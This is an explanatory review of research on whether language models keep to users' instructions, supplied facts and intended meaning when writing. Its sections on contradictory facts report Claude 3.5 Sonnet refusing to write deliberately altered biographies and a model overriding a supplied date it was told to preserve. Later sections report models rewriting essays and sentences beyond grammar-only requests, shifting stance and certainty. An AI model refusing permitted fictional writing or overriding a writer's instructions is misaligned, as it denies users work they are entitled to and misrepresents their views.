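The study's keyword test included few of the strongest models, and language models are known to struggle with exact counts. But rewording a task can trip up stronger models too. Kutomanov cites work in which Dong and colleagues gave models several close variants of each IFEval task and counted a success only if the model solved every variant. GPT-5, the most robust model tested, scored 18.3% lower than on the ordinary test.

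### Forbidden words

The birthday email's writer might want to ban "soon", so that the model can't replace the appointment with a vague promise. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied when such bans fail, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each of 2,500 prompts had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and Rana told the model not to use that word. Over 40,000 answers, the chance of a violation followed

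$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76\,P_0}}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability that the model would have given the word without the ban. For a word with a probability of 10%, the formula gives about a 6% chance of a violation. For a word with a probability of 90%, it gives 39%. The ban reduces the risk in both cases, but it is least reliable for the words a user is most likely to forbid, since nobody bothers to ban a word that the model wouldn't have written. (The formula describes averages, and individual prompts varied widely.)

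Rana found that when the ban failed, it was usually because it had not lowered the forbidden word's probability enough. Among words that the model was at least 80% likely to give, the ban cut the probability by 90 percentage points when it worked and by only 19 when it failed. Rana also found some support for the popular explanation that naming a word makes the model more likely to use it. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where it failed, compared with 13% of those where it worked. Rana suggests wording the request so that it doesn't name the word, but did not test this. For the email, that could mean asking for "the exact date and time" instead of banning "soon".

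A ban is easier to follow in a longer text than in a one-word answer, because the model has room to write around it. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using the most obvious related words. When the models weren't told which words were forbidden, they avoided them in only about 25 to 34% of descriptions. When the prompt listed the words, Google's small Gemma 3 model avoided them 98.5% of the time. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b did so 92.3% of the time with reasoning and 72.2% without it. Constrained decoding kept the words out almost every time.

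Large commercial models were already good at avoiding forbidden keywords in 2025. Purpura and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in more than 99% of their texts, compared with 81% for Llama 3.3 70B and 75% for the older Mixtral.

### Requests made many messages ago

All of this assumes that the model writes straight after reading the request. In a long conversation, a user may state a requirement once and expect it to hold for every later draft. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested this over 50 turns, with requirements taken from real conversations. When the user stated a single requirement at the start, accuracy fell by up to 12% by the last turn. When the user added or replaced requirements at random points, accuracy fell by 27% on average.

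The larger decline is harder to dismiss than the smaller one, which is uncertain because a judge model did the grading. Kutomanov points out that this judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of correct answers, and that nobody knows whether it made more mistakes as the conversations got longer.

A test called MMMT-IF, which Kutomanov also describes, avoided this problem by having a program check up to six requests over 20 turns. The share of requests that three models met fell from 81% in the first turn to 64% in the last. Repeating all the requests at the end of the prompt raised the share by 22 points on average. Much of the difficulty evidently lay in finding requests scattered through the conversation, which a user can fix by pasting the full list above the final request, such as "now write the email".

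Asking the model whether it remembers the requirements is a poor way to check that it is following them. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) cites a study by Kruthof in which models accurately restated requirements while breaking them. The paper itself deals with the reverse problem, in which requests keep affecting the output after the user has withdrawn them. Someone who bans the word "soon" and later changes their mind may have to check that the model no longer follows the ban.

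A model can also fail to follow a request within a single answer if it has a demanding task to do at the same time. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) combined IFEval's formatting requests with other tasks, such as solving arithmetic problems or summarising a long article. Compliance fell most for requests about the end of the answer. One DeepSeek model became 50% less likely to finish with a given phrase. Making the request more prominent in the prompt improved compliance by 13 to 21% in the tests with long articles. So a writer who wants a long letter to end with "See you at Café Ludmila" should probably make that request prominent and check that the letter ends that way.

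### Programs and judge models as graders

Chat users often use the model itself as a judge by asking it whether a draft contains everything they wanted. Harada and colleagues tested how well this works by having GPT-4o grade answers that a program had already checked. When the prompt made ten requests, GPT-4o passed 66% of the answers, but only 21% met all ten, so it must have passed more than half of the flawed answers. The gap was smaller with five requests, where GPT-4o passed 82% and 57% met all five.

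Even if a judge is right 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get all ten verdicts on an answer right only 66% of the time. Judges can also be biased. According to Kutomanov, GPT-4o gave higher marks to its own answers in the MMMT-IF experiments, and Gemini did the same.

Programs make mistakes too, usually by being too literal. IFEval's original check sometimes rejected an answer that had the required phrase in bold, because the formatting symbols prevented a match, so IFEval added a more lenient version. To check for "Café Ludmila", the search function in an email program is quicker and more reliable than a judge model.

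A search function can't check whether an email has a consistent tone or a clear purpose, so Purpura and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge whether texts met requests like these. They compared its judgments on 250 texts with those of two human experts. The agreement scores were 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the two experts.

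## Can a writer get every supplied fact in, and nothing else?

A search program can confirm that an email contains "Café Ludmila", but not that the email says the friends will meet there. Older software kept control of the facts by filling gaps in sentences that a person had written:

> Happy birthday, [NAME]! We are meeting on [DATE] at [TIME] at [PLACE].

A program that fills in this template from a table won't change the date, leave out the café or make up its opening hours. But it sends everyone the same sentences and can express only what the template's author foresaw. If Jonas is turning 40, the template has no place for that. The author could add optional sentences, but ten of them allow 1,024 combinations, and sentences written separately tend to sound stiff when combined.

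Data-to-text generation is the task of turning tables and other structured data into prose. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) lists weather forecasts, basketball reports and chart captions among its uses. Language models made such texts fluent, but unlike templates, they don't guarantee that a text contains the supplied facts and nothing else. In a 2024 study by Kasner and Dusek, which Song and colleagues build on, 76 to 86% of the texts from several small open models contained at least one factual or semantic error.

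### Counting omissions and additions

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can keep to the claims it is given. The model receives an instruction and a list of claims. In the strict version, its text must contain every claim on the list and no others. In a looser version, meant for tasks such as summarising, the model may leave claims out but may not add any.

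To score a text, a language model splits it into claims and checks which of them mean the same as a claim on the list. "We might meet" shouldn't count as a match for "we will meet". Two shares follow from this comparison:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims in the text that are on the list}}{\text{all claims in the text}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{claims on the list that are in the text}}{\text{all claims on the list}}$$

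Precision falls when the model adds something, and recall falls when it leaves something out. The F1 score combines them, and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose someone gives a model 20 claims for a speech about a retiring colleague. The speech contains 22 claims, of which 18 match the list. Recall is 18/20, or 0.90, because two claims are missing. Precision is 18/22, or 0.82, because the model added four. The F1 score is 0.86. An altered fact lowers both recall and precision. If a date is 13 March in the list but 14 March in the speech, one claim is missing and another is unsupported.

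Early methods for checking the facts in long texts mostly measured precision, so they couldn't reliably detect an incomplete answer (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025, *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*).

### How often a text is perfect

He and colleagues built PIC-Bench, a test with about 1,200 items from eight writing tasks. In six tasks the model must use all the supplied claims, and in the other two it can choose which to use. They tested ten open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest in the group.

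On the six all-claims tasks, no model averaged more than 30% perfect texts. GPT-4o came closest of these twelve, with 27.9% perfect texts and an average F1 of 90.5 out of 100. On the two looser tasks, 67.7% of its texts had no unsupported claims.

GPT-4o's results varied widely between the all-claims tasks. The last column of this table shows the calculated number of texts that would be perfect if each supplied claim independently had a 95% chance of coming out right.

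| Task | Claims supplied, average | F1 | Perfect texts | Expected at 95% per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple explanations | 12.5 | 93.9 | 47.3% | 53% |
| Answers to experts' questions | 13.5 | 92.7 | 47.4% | 50% |
| Answers about history | 19.2 | 96.1 | 37.3% | 37% |
| Short biographies | 20.1 | 94.0 | 27.0% | 36% |
| Short biographies with the wrong name | 20.1 | 74.6 | 0.9% | 36% |
| Long biographies | 50.5 | 91.9 | 7.7% | 7% |

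The calculation is rough, since it ignores additions and assumes every text in a task has the average number of claims. But it comes fairly close, except for the biographies with the wrong name. GPT-4o's F1 was almost as high for 50 claims as for 13, while its share of perfect texts fell from 47% to 8%.

Some of the texts that failed were probably fine. GPT-4o mini checked them, and a perfect text with 20 claims passes only if the model gets 40 verdicts right, 20 for precision and 20 for recall. He et al. acknowledge that errors in splitting and checking claims can add up.

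A program could get a perfect score by pasting the claims one after another, but the result, like text from a template, would read badly. The researchers tried this and had a second judge model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the result carried out the instruction. The pasted claims averaged 2.01, compared with 3.75 for texts by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

### Training a model to keep to the list

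Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average F1 of all the models, 69.1. He et al. trained it further in two stages and called the result PIC-LM.

In the first stage, they took existing pairs of instructions and good answers, extracted the claims from each answer, and added them to the instruction. They kept the pairs whose answers matched the claims well and trained the model to imitate those answers. This raised its F1 to 81.9.

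The second stage trained the model to detect mismatches between a text and a list. The researchers removed some claims from a list at random and had the model write a new text from the shorter list. If the full list for Jonas's email includes the café and the shorter one doesn't, the email that names the café is the better text for the full list but the worse one for the shorter list, because it contains a fact that the shorter list doesn't supply. The researchers trained the model to give the better text for each list a higher probability. Nobody had to grade the texts, since the list determines which one is better.

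Each example could teach the model to prefer either the original text or the shortened one. The researchers didn't want the model to imitate a shortened text that had lost so much that it no longer answered the instruction. So they used another model to measure how probable the end of each text was, given the instruction without any claims. When the shortened text was much less probable than the original, they taught the model to prefer the original.

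After this stage, the average F1 was 91.0, slightly above GPT-4o's, and 28.0% of the texts were perfect. The rating for following instructions also rose a little, to 3.92. On the looser tasks, PIC-LM's average precision was higher than GPT-4o's (93.3 against 90.2), but fewer of its texts were free of unsupported claims (52.9% against 67.7%).

A small model can learn to stick to a list of supplied facts. Neither model size nor reasoning explains the scores well. Three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models scored about the same as the untrained 8-billion-parameter models, and the scores of the three 70-billion-parameter models differed a good deal.

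Song and colleagues also selected different subsets of the facts in each record, had a large model write a text about each subset, and trained small models on the results. In all five subject areas, these models made fewer errors than models of the same size without this training. They also checked how much of the data the texts covered, because a model can reduce its errors by including fewer facts.

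### Facts that contradict the model's training

In the table, GPT-4o did worst on biographies with the wrong name. The researchers swapped one famous person for another in both the instruction and the claims, so the model had to describe Oscar Wilde, for example, as the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics. GPT-4o's F1 fell by about 19 points from its score on the unaltered biographies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 93.1 to 1.0, mainly because it refused to write the altered ones.

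Many people supply facts that conflict with a model's training, even if few need a biography of Oscar Wilde the physicist. For example, a novelist may invent an alternative history, or a company may have changed its director since the model's training ended.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that this matters much less than the Wilde example implies. Nine open models received sets of one to nine facts and had to express each set in one or a few sentences. The facts came from questions about Czech and Slovak matters, many of them obscure. Each set had a true version, a false version with names, places or dates swapped for others of the same kind, and a fictional version with invented ones. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers.

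A judge model, Kimi K3, graded faithfulness from 1 to 5. On average, texts written from false facts scored only 0.049 points lower than texts written from true ones, and texts written from fictional facts scored 0.030 points lower. The two largest models averaged 4.94 for true facts and 4.92 for false ones.

The study also tests newer models on short lists of facts than PIC-Bench, whose strongest models date from 2024. With Kimi as the judge, the two largest models left out a fact in at most 0.5% of their texts, and the rate was even lower with a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Unsupported information appeared in less than 1% of these models' texts by Kimi's ratings, but in 3 to 11% by DeepSeek's. Longer lists made little difference to the strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 4.96 at every list length. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, fell from 3.69 with one fact to 3.25 with four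 to nine.

The choice of judge also affected the main result. Under DeepSeek's grading, false facts lowered scores by 0.177 points, more than three times the drop under Kimi's. To decide which judge to trust, Kochelka and colleagues graded some texts themselves. On 108 texts that they hadn't used to adjust the judge's instructions, Kimi matched their grades 71% of the time and DeepSeek 48%. They say that if they had used only DeepSeek, they could have concluded that the models resisted false facts.

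Even Kimi graded texts based on true facts more leniently. It scored them 0.35 points higher than humans did, but scored texts based on false facts only 0.16 points higher. This difference of 0.19 is about four times the remaining effect of 0.049 that the study was designed to measure, so that effect may well come from the judge.

When asked to sort the inputs into true, false and fictional, the best model was right only 54% of the time, and guessing would have given 33%. But the large models scored almost the same on inputs they had classified as false (4.92) as on those they had classified as true (4.94), so a failure to recognise false facts doesn't seem to explain their scores on false inputs. Only the small models showed a big gap (3.44 for false, 3.88 for true).

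There were exceptions. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, although the prompt told it to preserve every value exactly. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl hadn't been born yet. The researchers then tried telling the models to treat all the facts as authoritative and not to correct them, but the average score barely changed.

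### Why answering questions is different

Studies of question answering have found that models resist false information much more strongly. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) attribute this difference to the kind of task. They gave six models passages that either agreed with or contradicted what the models had learned in training, and varied what the models had to do with the passages.

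When a passage contradicted their training, all six models did worse at answering multiple-choice questions from the passage alone. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its training. Contradictions made almost no difference when the task was to copy out the sentence that answered a question.

Putting a supplied fact into a sentence is close to copying. The model can write that the battle took place in 2013 without assessing whether it did. A question about the date is more likely to draw on what the model has learned, even when the instruction says not to use it. This would explain why Kochelka and colleagues found so little resistance to supplied facts. The Oscar Wilde biographies show that the rule has limits, since they were also writing tasks with supplied facts, although nearly every claim in them contradicted the well-known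 facts of his life.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that models usually repeat a single false statement from the prompt, even when answering questions. Each of 450 questions came with a sentence that gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that wrong answer 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so 98% of the time.

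The models were less likely to use a supplied answer if they had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. Claude and GPT-5.5 switched to the supplied answer about 85% of the time, but only about 71% of the time for the best-known subjects. DeepSeek V3 switched in 53% of cases overall. Something similar might happen when a user corrects a fact in a model's draft, although the experiment didn't test drafts.

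The instruction mattered most. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the document's answer practically every time. But when told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini gave the document's answer in only 6 to 12% of cases.

This seems to conflict with the 31-point drop for GPT-5.2, which was also told to rely on the passage. The materials may explain some of the difference. Jeripity Venkata used one plain sentence that stated the answer. The passages in *Task Matters* were longer, often required some inference, and were sometimes absurd. One attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. The true answer was also among the options. For a writer, this suggests stating an unusual fact in one plain sentence and telling the model to use only the supplied facts.

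### When the model objects

A model can also refuse to use a supplied fact, or openly correct it. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with realistic requests, from updating private notes to drafting an official leaflet. Each request came with a document that made a false claim about health, psychology or economics. The researchers used only questions that all five models could answer correctly on their own.

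GPT-5.4 tended to carry out the request and correct the false claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, especially when the text was meant for readers who would rely on it. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible false claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

Whether an objection helps depends on the writer. Someone drafting a health leaflet will be grateful for a correction, while a novelist who wants a world with different medicine has to argue with the tool. The pattern suits neither of them well, because the tool is most likely to object to wild inventions like the novelist's and least likely to object to plausible mistakes like the leaflet writer's.

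The same conflict arises when a model is asked to check the finished text. *Task Matters* describes a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache. A model answered from the passage, as instructed, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful. In a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with people less closely than people agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A novelist who asks a model to compare a chapter with a list of invented facts may get similar false alarms.

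### Facts that go missing in long texts

A birthday email has room for four facts. A report or family history may need a hundred, and then omissions become the main problem.

*LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on seven tasks with target lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. In one task, the model had to write a biography that included every fact on a list, and the list grew with the target length. Across all lengths, OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest for covering the facts, narrowly ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, with both at about 89 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 83.

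As the texts grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1's average score over all seven tasks fell from 64 to 42, and GPT-4o's fell from 56 to 25. Those averages include repairing code and putting paragraphs in order, so they don't show how much of the decline came from lost facts.

Xiao and colleagues sorted the failures in a sample of 1,400 outputs from one model, Qwen3-32B. The model left out required facts in 156 cases and made up facts in 27.

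Models also seem to have more trouble than people in drawing on long sources. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared summaries of scientific papers by people and by models. For the shortest third of the papers, the human summaries scored 0.18 points higher for informativeness and 0.26 higher for faithfulness. For the longest third, the gaps were 0.54 and 0.57. This isn't a direct test of including every fact, because a summary is supposed to leave things out.

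Long texts can also contradict themselves. According to *Lost in Stories* (2026), the number of inconsistencies in a story by a language model grows roughly in proportion to the story's length. The correlation was very strong for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.97) and weaker for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.48). A story might give a character's birthday correctly on page 2 and get it wrong on page 30. Checking only that the right date appears somewhere would miss the error.

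Newer models don't necessarily cover more of the supplied facts. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) had models answer questions from politically framed sources. Qwen3-32B's answers were about as long as those of the older, smaller Qwen2-7B (93 and 94 words), but covered 19 percentage points less of the reference facts. The newer model may have paraphrased more, which makes facts harder to match, and the task didn't ask for every fact. A writer who wants them all should say so, because a model may treat a list of facts as material to choose from.

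Dejl and colleagues compared three automatic methods for finding omissions. One splits the source and the text into small statements and checks which follow from which. Another turns the facts into questions and compares the answers found in the source with those found in the text. The simplest gives a language model the source and the text together and asks what is missing. It worked surprisingly well compared with the other two, but it was less robust and its results were harder to trace.

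Anyone with a chat assistant can use the simple method, and even an imperfect check helps. If a text has 50 supplied facts and each has a 95% chance of being right, two or three will be wrong on average. Suppose the writer finds these errors and asks for only those to be fixed. If each repair also works 95% of the time and nothing else changes, the chance of a perfect text rises from about 8% to 88%.

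### Giving the supplied facts more weight

Decoding can also make a model rely more on what the user supplied. The best-known method, context-aware decoding, comes from a 2024 paper by Shi and colleagues. At each step, the program runs the model twice, once with the supplied facts in the prompt and once without them. It then favours the tokens that the facts have made more probable:

$$\text{score}(y) = \ln p_{\text{with}}(y) + \gamma\,\big[\ln p_{\text{with}}(y) - \ln p_{\text{without}}(y)\big]$$

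Here *y* is a candidate for the next token, and γ sets the strength. With γ = 0, the model writes as usual. As with Keyword2Text, the program turns the scores back into probabilities before it picks a token.

This example about the Battle of White Mountain uses invented probabilities and treats each year as a single token. The user has supplied the year 2013, but the model still gives 1620 a higher probability.

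| Year | Probability with the supplied fact | Probability without it | Probability after decoding with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1620 | 60% | 90% | 2% |
| 2013 | 40% | 1% | 98% |

The supplied fact made 2013 forty times more probable and 1620 less probable, and the method amplifies both changes.

The same amplification can spoil an answer that was already right. Suppose the passage dates the battle to 8 November 1620, and a user asks for the year. With the passage, the model gives "1620" a probability of 90% and "November" 10%. Without it, the probabilities are 80% and 0.5%. The passage hardly changes the probability of "1620", because the model already gave the year a high probability, but it makes "November" twenty times more probable. Decoding with γ = 1 raises the probability of "November" to 66%, and the model gives the wrong answer.

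Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, refined the method in November 2026. They noticed that the usual comparison changes two things at once. It removes the passage, and it also changes the instruction to use the passage. Their version, factorized contrastive decoding, separates the two:

$$\text{score}(y) = \ell(y) + \gamma_D\,\big[\ell(y) - \ell_D(y)\big] + \gamma_E\,\big[\ell(y) - \ell_E(y)\big]$$

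The term ℓ(*y*) is the logarithm of the token's probability with the full prompt. For ℓ<sub>D</sub>, the program replaces the instruction with its opposite, which tells the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. For ℓ<sub>E</sub>, it keeps the instruction but replaces the passage with an unrelated one. If γ<sub>D</sub> is zero and the program omits the passage instead of replacing it, the formula reduces to context-aware decoding.

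Swapping the passage typically changed the model's predictions about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction. But the instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's training. When the passage and training agreed, the instruction's effect shrank by 59% and the passage's by 31%. The program can therefore amplify the instruction strongly without doing much harm in ordinary cases. Lee and colleagues set γ<sub>D</sub> to 1 and γ<sub>E</sub> to 0.5.

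The methods were tested on six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The scores, out of 100, measure how well the answers matched the passage.

| Decoding method | Passage contradicts training | Passage agrees with training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 |

The refinement kept most of the gain on contradictory passages and avoided the loss on ordinary ones. Of the answers that sampling got right on ordinary passages, context-aware decoding got 7.1% wrong and the refinement got 3.7% wrong.

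Users of hosted chat services can't use either method, just as they can't use most of the methods for forcing keywords. Both also take more computation, because the program has to run two or three prompts in parallel. Training can achieve more when it's possible. When He and colleagues had models answer ambiguous questions from retrieved passages, context-aware decoding raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 52.5 to 56.2, while PIC-LM, trained from the same model, scored 61.5.

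Both decoding methods amplify the difference that the supplied facts make to the model's prediction of the next token, but neither tracks which facts the text still lacks. If the prompt mentions the café but the model is about to end the email without mentioning it, there may be little difference to amplify. The tests used short answers, which leave few opportunities for such omissions.

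## Does the text still say what the writer meant?

An email can give Jonas the right day, time and café and still misrepresent the sender. If the writer typed "I think I can make it" and the model changed it to "I'll be there", both versions might pass a check against a short list of facts. To study changes like this, researchers compare a model's version of a text with one the writer produced without help, or ask other people how they interpret each.

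### Grammar edits that changed the argument

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them themselves after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with five kinds of instruction: improve the essay in general, make only necessary corrections, fix only the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it.

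One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When told to fix only the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready". The edit dropped "perhaps", swapped the two sides of the comparison and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The new sentence barely makes sense, because the reason it gives supports introducing the cars now.

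The prompt also included the expert's comments, and the expert may have requested changes to the content. That could explain the added condition, but it is unlikely to explain the swapped comparison.

The researchers measured the changes across all the essays by computing an embedding of each draft, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The students' revisions of their own essays moved the embeddings a little, in many directions, while the models' revisions of the same drafts moved them much further and mostly in one direction. This shift was largest when the models completed or expanded an essay, but still considerable when they had to correct only the grammar.

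However, embeddings reflect style as well as meaning. "See you at seven" and "Our meeting will commence at 7 pm" would get different embeddings, even though Jonas would turn up at the same time after reading either one. In reply, Abdulhai and colleagues report that other embedding models gave the same pattern. Even when told to make minimal edits, the language models used 31 to 56% fewer pronouns and 40 to 87% more adjectives, while the students' own revisions typically changed the use of each part of speech by less than 5%.

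These checks show that the models rewrote far more than anyone asked. But counts of pronouns and adjectives also measure style, so they don't show how often the meaning changed. The best evidence that the meaning changed is pairs like the one about the perks and cons, and those are selected examples. All three models were also smaller, cheaper ones.

### Essays that took no side

The same paper describes an experiment in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. Of these, 28 took little or no text from the model, including 12 who refused to let it write any of the essay. The other 27 used it heavily.

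GPT-4o classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the people without access. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as the people who had written alone.

The study assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness may be more inclined to leave the writing to a model, and might have written a neutral essay anyway. A properly randomised analysis would compare all 55 people with access to the 45 without. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the generated essays fail to convey their users' opinions, which is plausible, but a comparison between different people can't show it.

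### What readers thought of the writers

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by comparing texts from the same writers, and used human readers instead of embeddings. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political proposals, such as compulsory Covid vaccination. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph, and the writers edited it until they felt it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

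On scales from 0 to 100, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI-assisted paragraphs than in their own. They also seemed clearer, friendlier and better educated. The model changed less when the writer supplied more. Across 20 scales, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model received only the writer's agreement rating, and 4.8 points when it received the full paragraph with a request to rewrite it.

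The findings of more extreme writers and more neutral essays seem hard to reconcile. They may differ because the models that made writers seem more extreme always had the writer's position, whereas a person who asks for an essay about money and happiness may not state one. A model might argue a position more forcefully than the writer would if given one, and cover both sides otherwise. Neither study tested this explanation.

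The writers did little to correct the shift. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Yet most said they wouldn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. In a follow-up experiment, a warning that AI tends to do this had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they chose. People who write under their own names, with something at stake, may well be more careful.

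The model's behaviour was also difficult to change. Telling it to preserve the writer's stance lowered the shift toward extreme views from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then had the model write several paragraphs and used programs trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's stance. This cut the shift to 3.4 points, but writers then preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. The selected paragraphs made writers seem less extreme, but also less confident and clear, which were qualities they had liked.

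Röttger and colleagues treat the writer's own paragraph as the correct version, which can count an improvement by the model as a distortion. A person who writes awkwardly may come across as less sure than they are. When writers preferred the AI paragraph, about half said one reason was that it reflected their opinion better. The ratings show that the model changed what strangers thought of the writer, but it is less certain that the new impression was less accurate.

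### Different writers, similar texts

If a model pushes many people's texts in the same direction, the texts become more alike. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared 300 essays by 38 freelance writers, a third written alone, a third with suggestions from GPT-3 and a third with suggestions from InstructGPT. It summarised each essay as a list of key points and scored the overlap between essays on the same topic from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists). The average was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT.

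Only the essays written with InstructGPT were significantly less varied than those written alone. The effect was small and came from the model's sentences. The parts that people typed themselves were as varied as the essays written alone.

In the British experiment, readers' impressions of the writers converged too. The standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 points for people's own paragraphs to 20.5 for the AI-assisted ones. Writers who had seemed unsure gained about 18 points, while those who had seemed confident gained less than 3. Part of that gap is a statistical effect, because a writer whose first paragraph got unusually low ratings would probably get higher ratings on any second one. Castro and colleagues' mathematical model predicts this sort of narrowing, with the most unusual users moving furthest toward the average.

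If a writer wants to express doubt about a policy, text that sounds more confident no longer makes their point, though the added confidence may be welcome in a job application.

### From "may" to "is"

Confidence can also change within a single sentence. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) suggests testing for such changes by looking for a situation that the original allows and the new version rules out. If a mineral contains 1.49% water, "roughly 1.5 percent" is true but "exactly 1.5 percent" is false. Similarly, "some streams" allows exceptions that "all streams" rules out, and an effect that "may persist" could also disappear.

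Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models make changes of this kind. Five models reworded 397 sentences from scientific papers, once as a plain paraphrase and once in the style of The New York Times. They also reworded 800 sentences from radiology reports, once as a paraphrase and once in simple language for a patient. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, then decided which version expressed more certainty. It was given each pair twice, once in each order, without being told which version was the original.

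The models changed how certain the text sounded in 12.5% to 75.3% of rewrites, depending on the model and the task. News style caused the most changes, with phrases such as "scientists have discovered" replacing more careful ones. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one example, a radiologist named a lung disease as a possible explanation for what a scan showed, but the model's paraphrase presented it as the cause.

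Larger models did not solve the problem. The table gives the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies.

| Model | Science news: more certain | Science news: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

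GPT-5.4 made science news less certain twice as often as it made it more certain, so exaggeration isn't universal.

Many readers wouldn't notice some of these changes. When 129 people judged 240 of the pairs, they agreed with each other only weakly. The judge model matched the group's average better than a typical participant did (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34), so it is a reasonable guide to the overall rate but not to any one sentence.

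People exaggerate too. According to the same judge, human-written news versions of the findings differed in certainty from the originals in 24% of cases, compared with 44 to 75% for the five models. The comparison is rough because the journalists could add context and choose their own angle.

Telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty reduced the share of claims that came back stronger or weaker from 64% to 42% for news, averaged over the five models, and from 51% to 40% for paraphrases. The instruction about certainty mainly made the models understate about as often as they exaggerated. That helps someone who averages over thousands of sentences, but a person with one sentence still has about a 40% chance of getting back a stronger or weaker claim.

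Always picking the most probable token made the problem worse, mostly by making the text sound more certain. The model may have learned to prefer confident phrasing, but Belem and colleagues could not establish the cause.

Kaliutau cites a 2026 paper by Nnamdi and colleagues that calls this problem "epistemic erosion" and treats it as a type of error separate from made-up facts. The problem occurs in clinical, legal and scientific text. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a test for clinical text, separately counts cases where a model turns a suspected diagnosis into a definite one, makes it sound more certain but not definite, or adds doubt the doctor never expressed.

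Published writing also shows signs of this. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts of machine-learning papers from before and after language models became widespread. Cautious words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "prove" stayed level. The pattern fits what would happen if models were removing the caution, but authors may have become bolder for other reasons.

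### Checkers that approve the change

A writer could ask a second model to check that a rewrite keeps the original meaning. Kaliutau tested this by making one change in each of 80 short passages. Forty changes concerned possibility ("may" to "will"), 29 concerned frequency or quantity ("often" to "always") and 11 concerned precision ("roughly" to "exactly").

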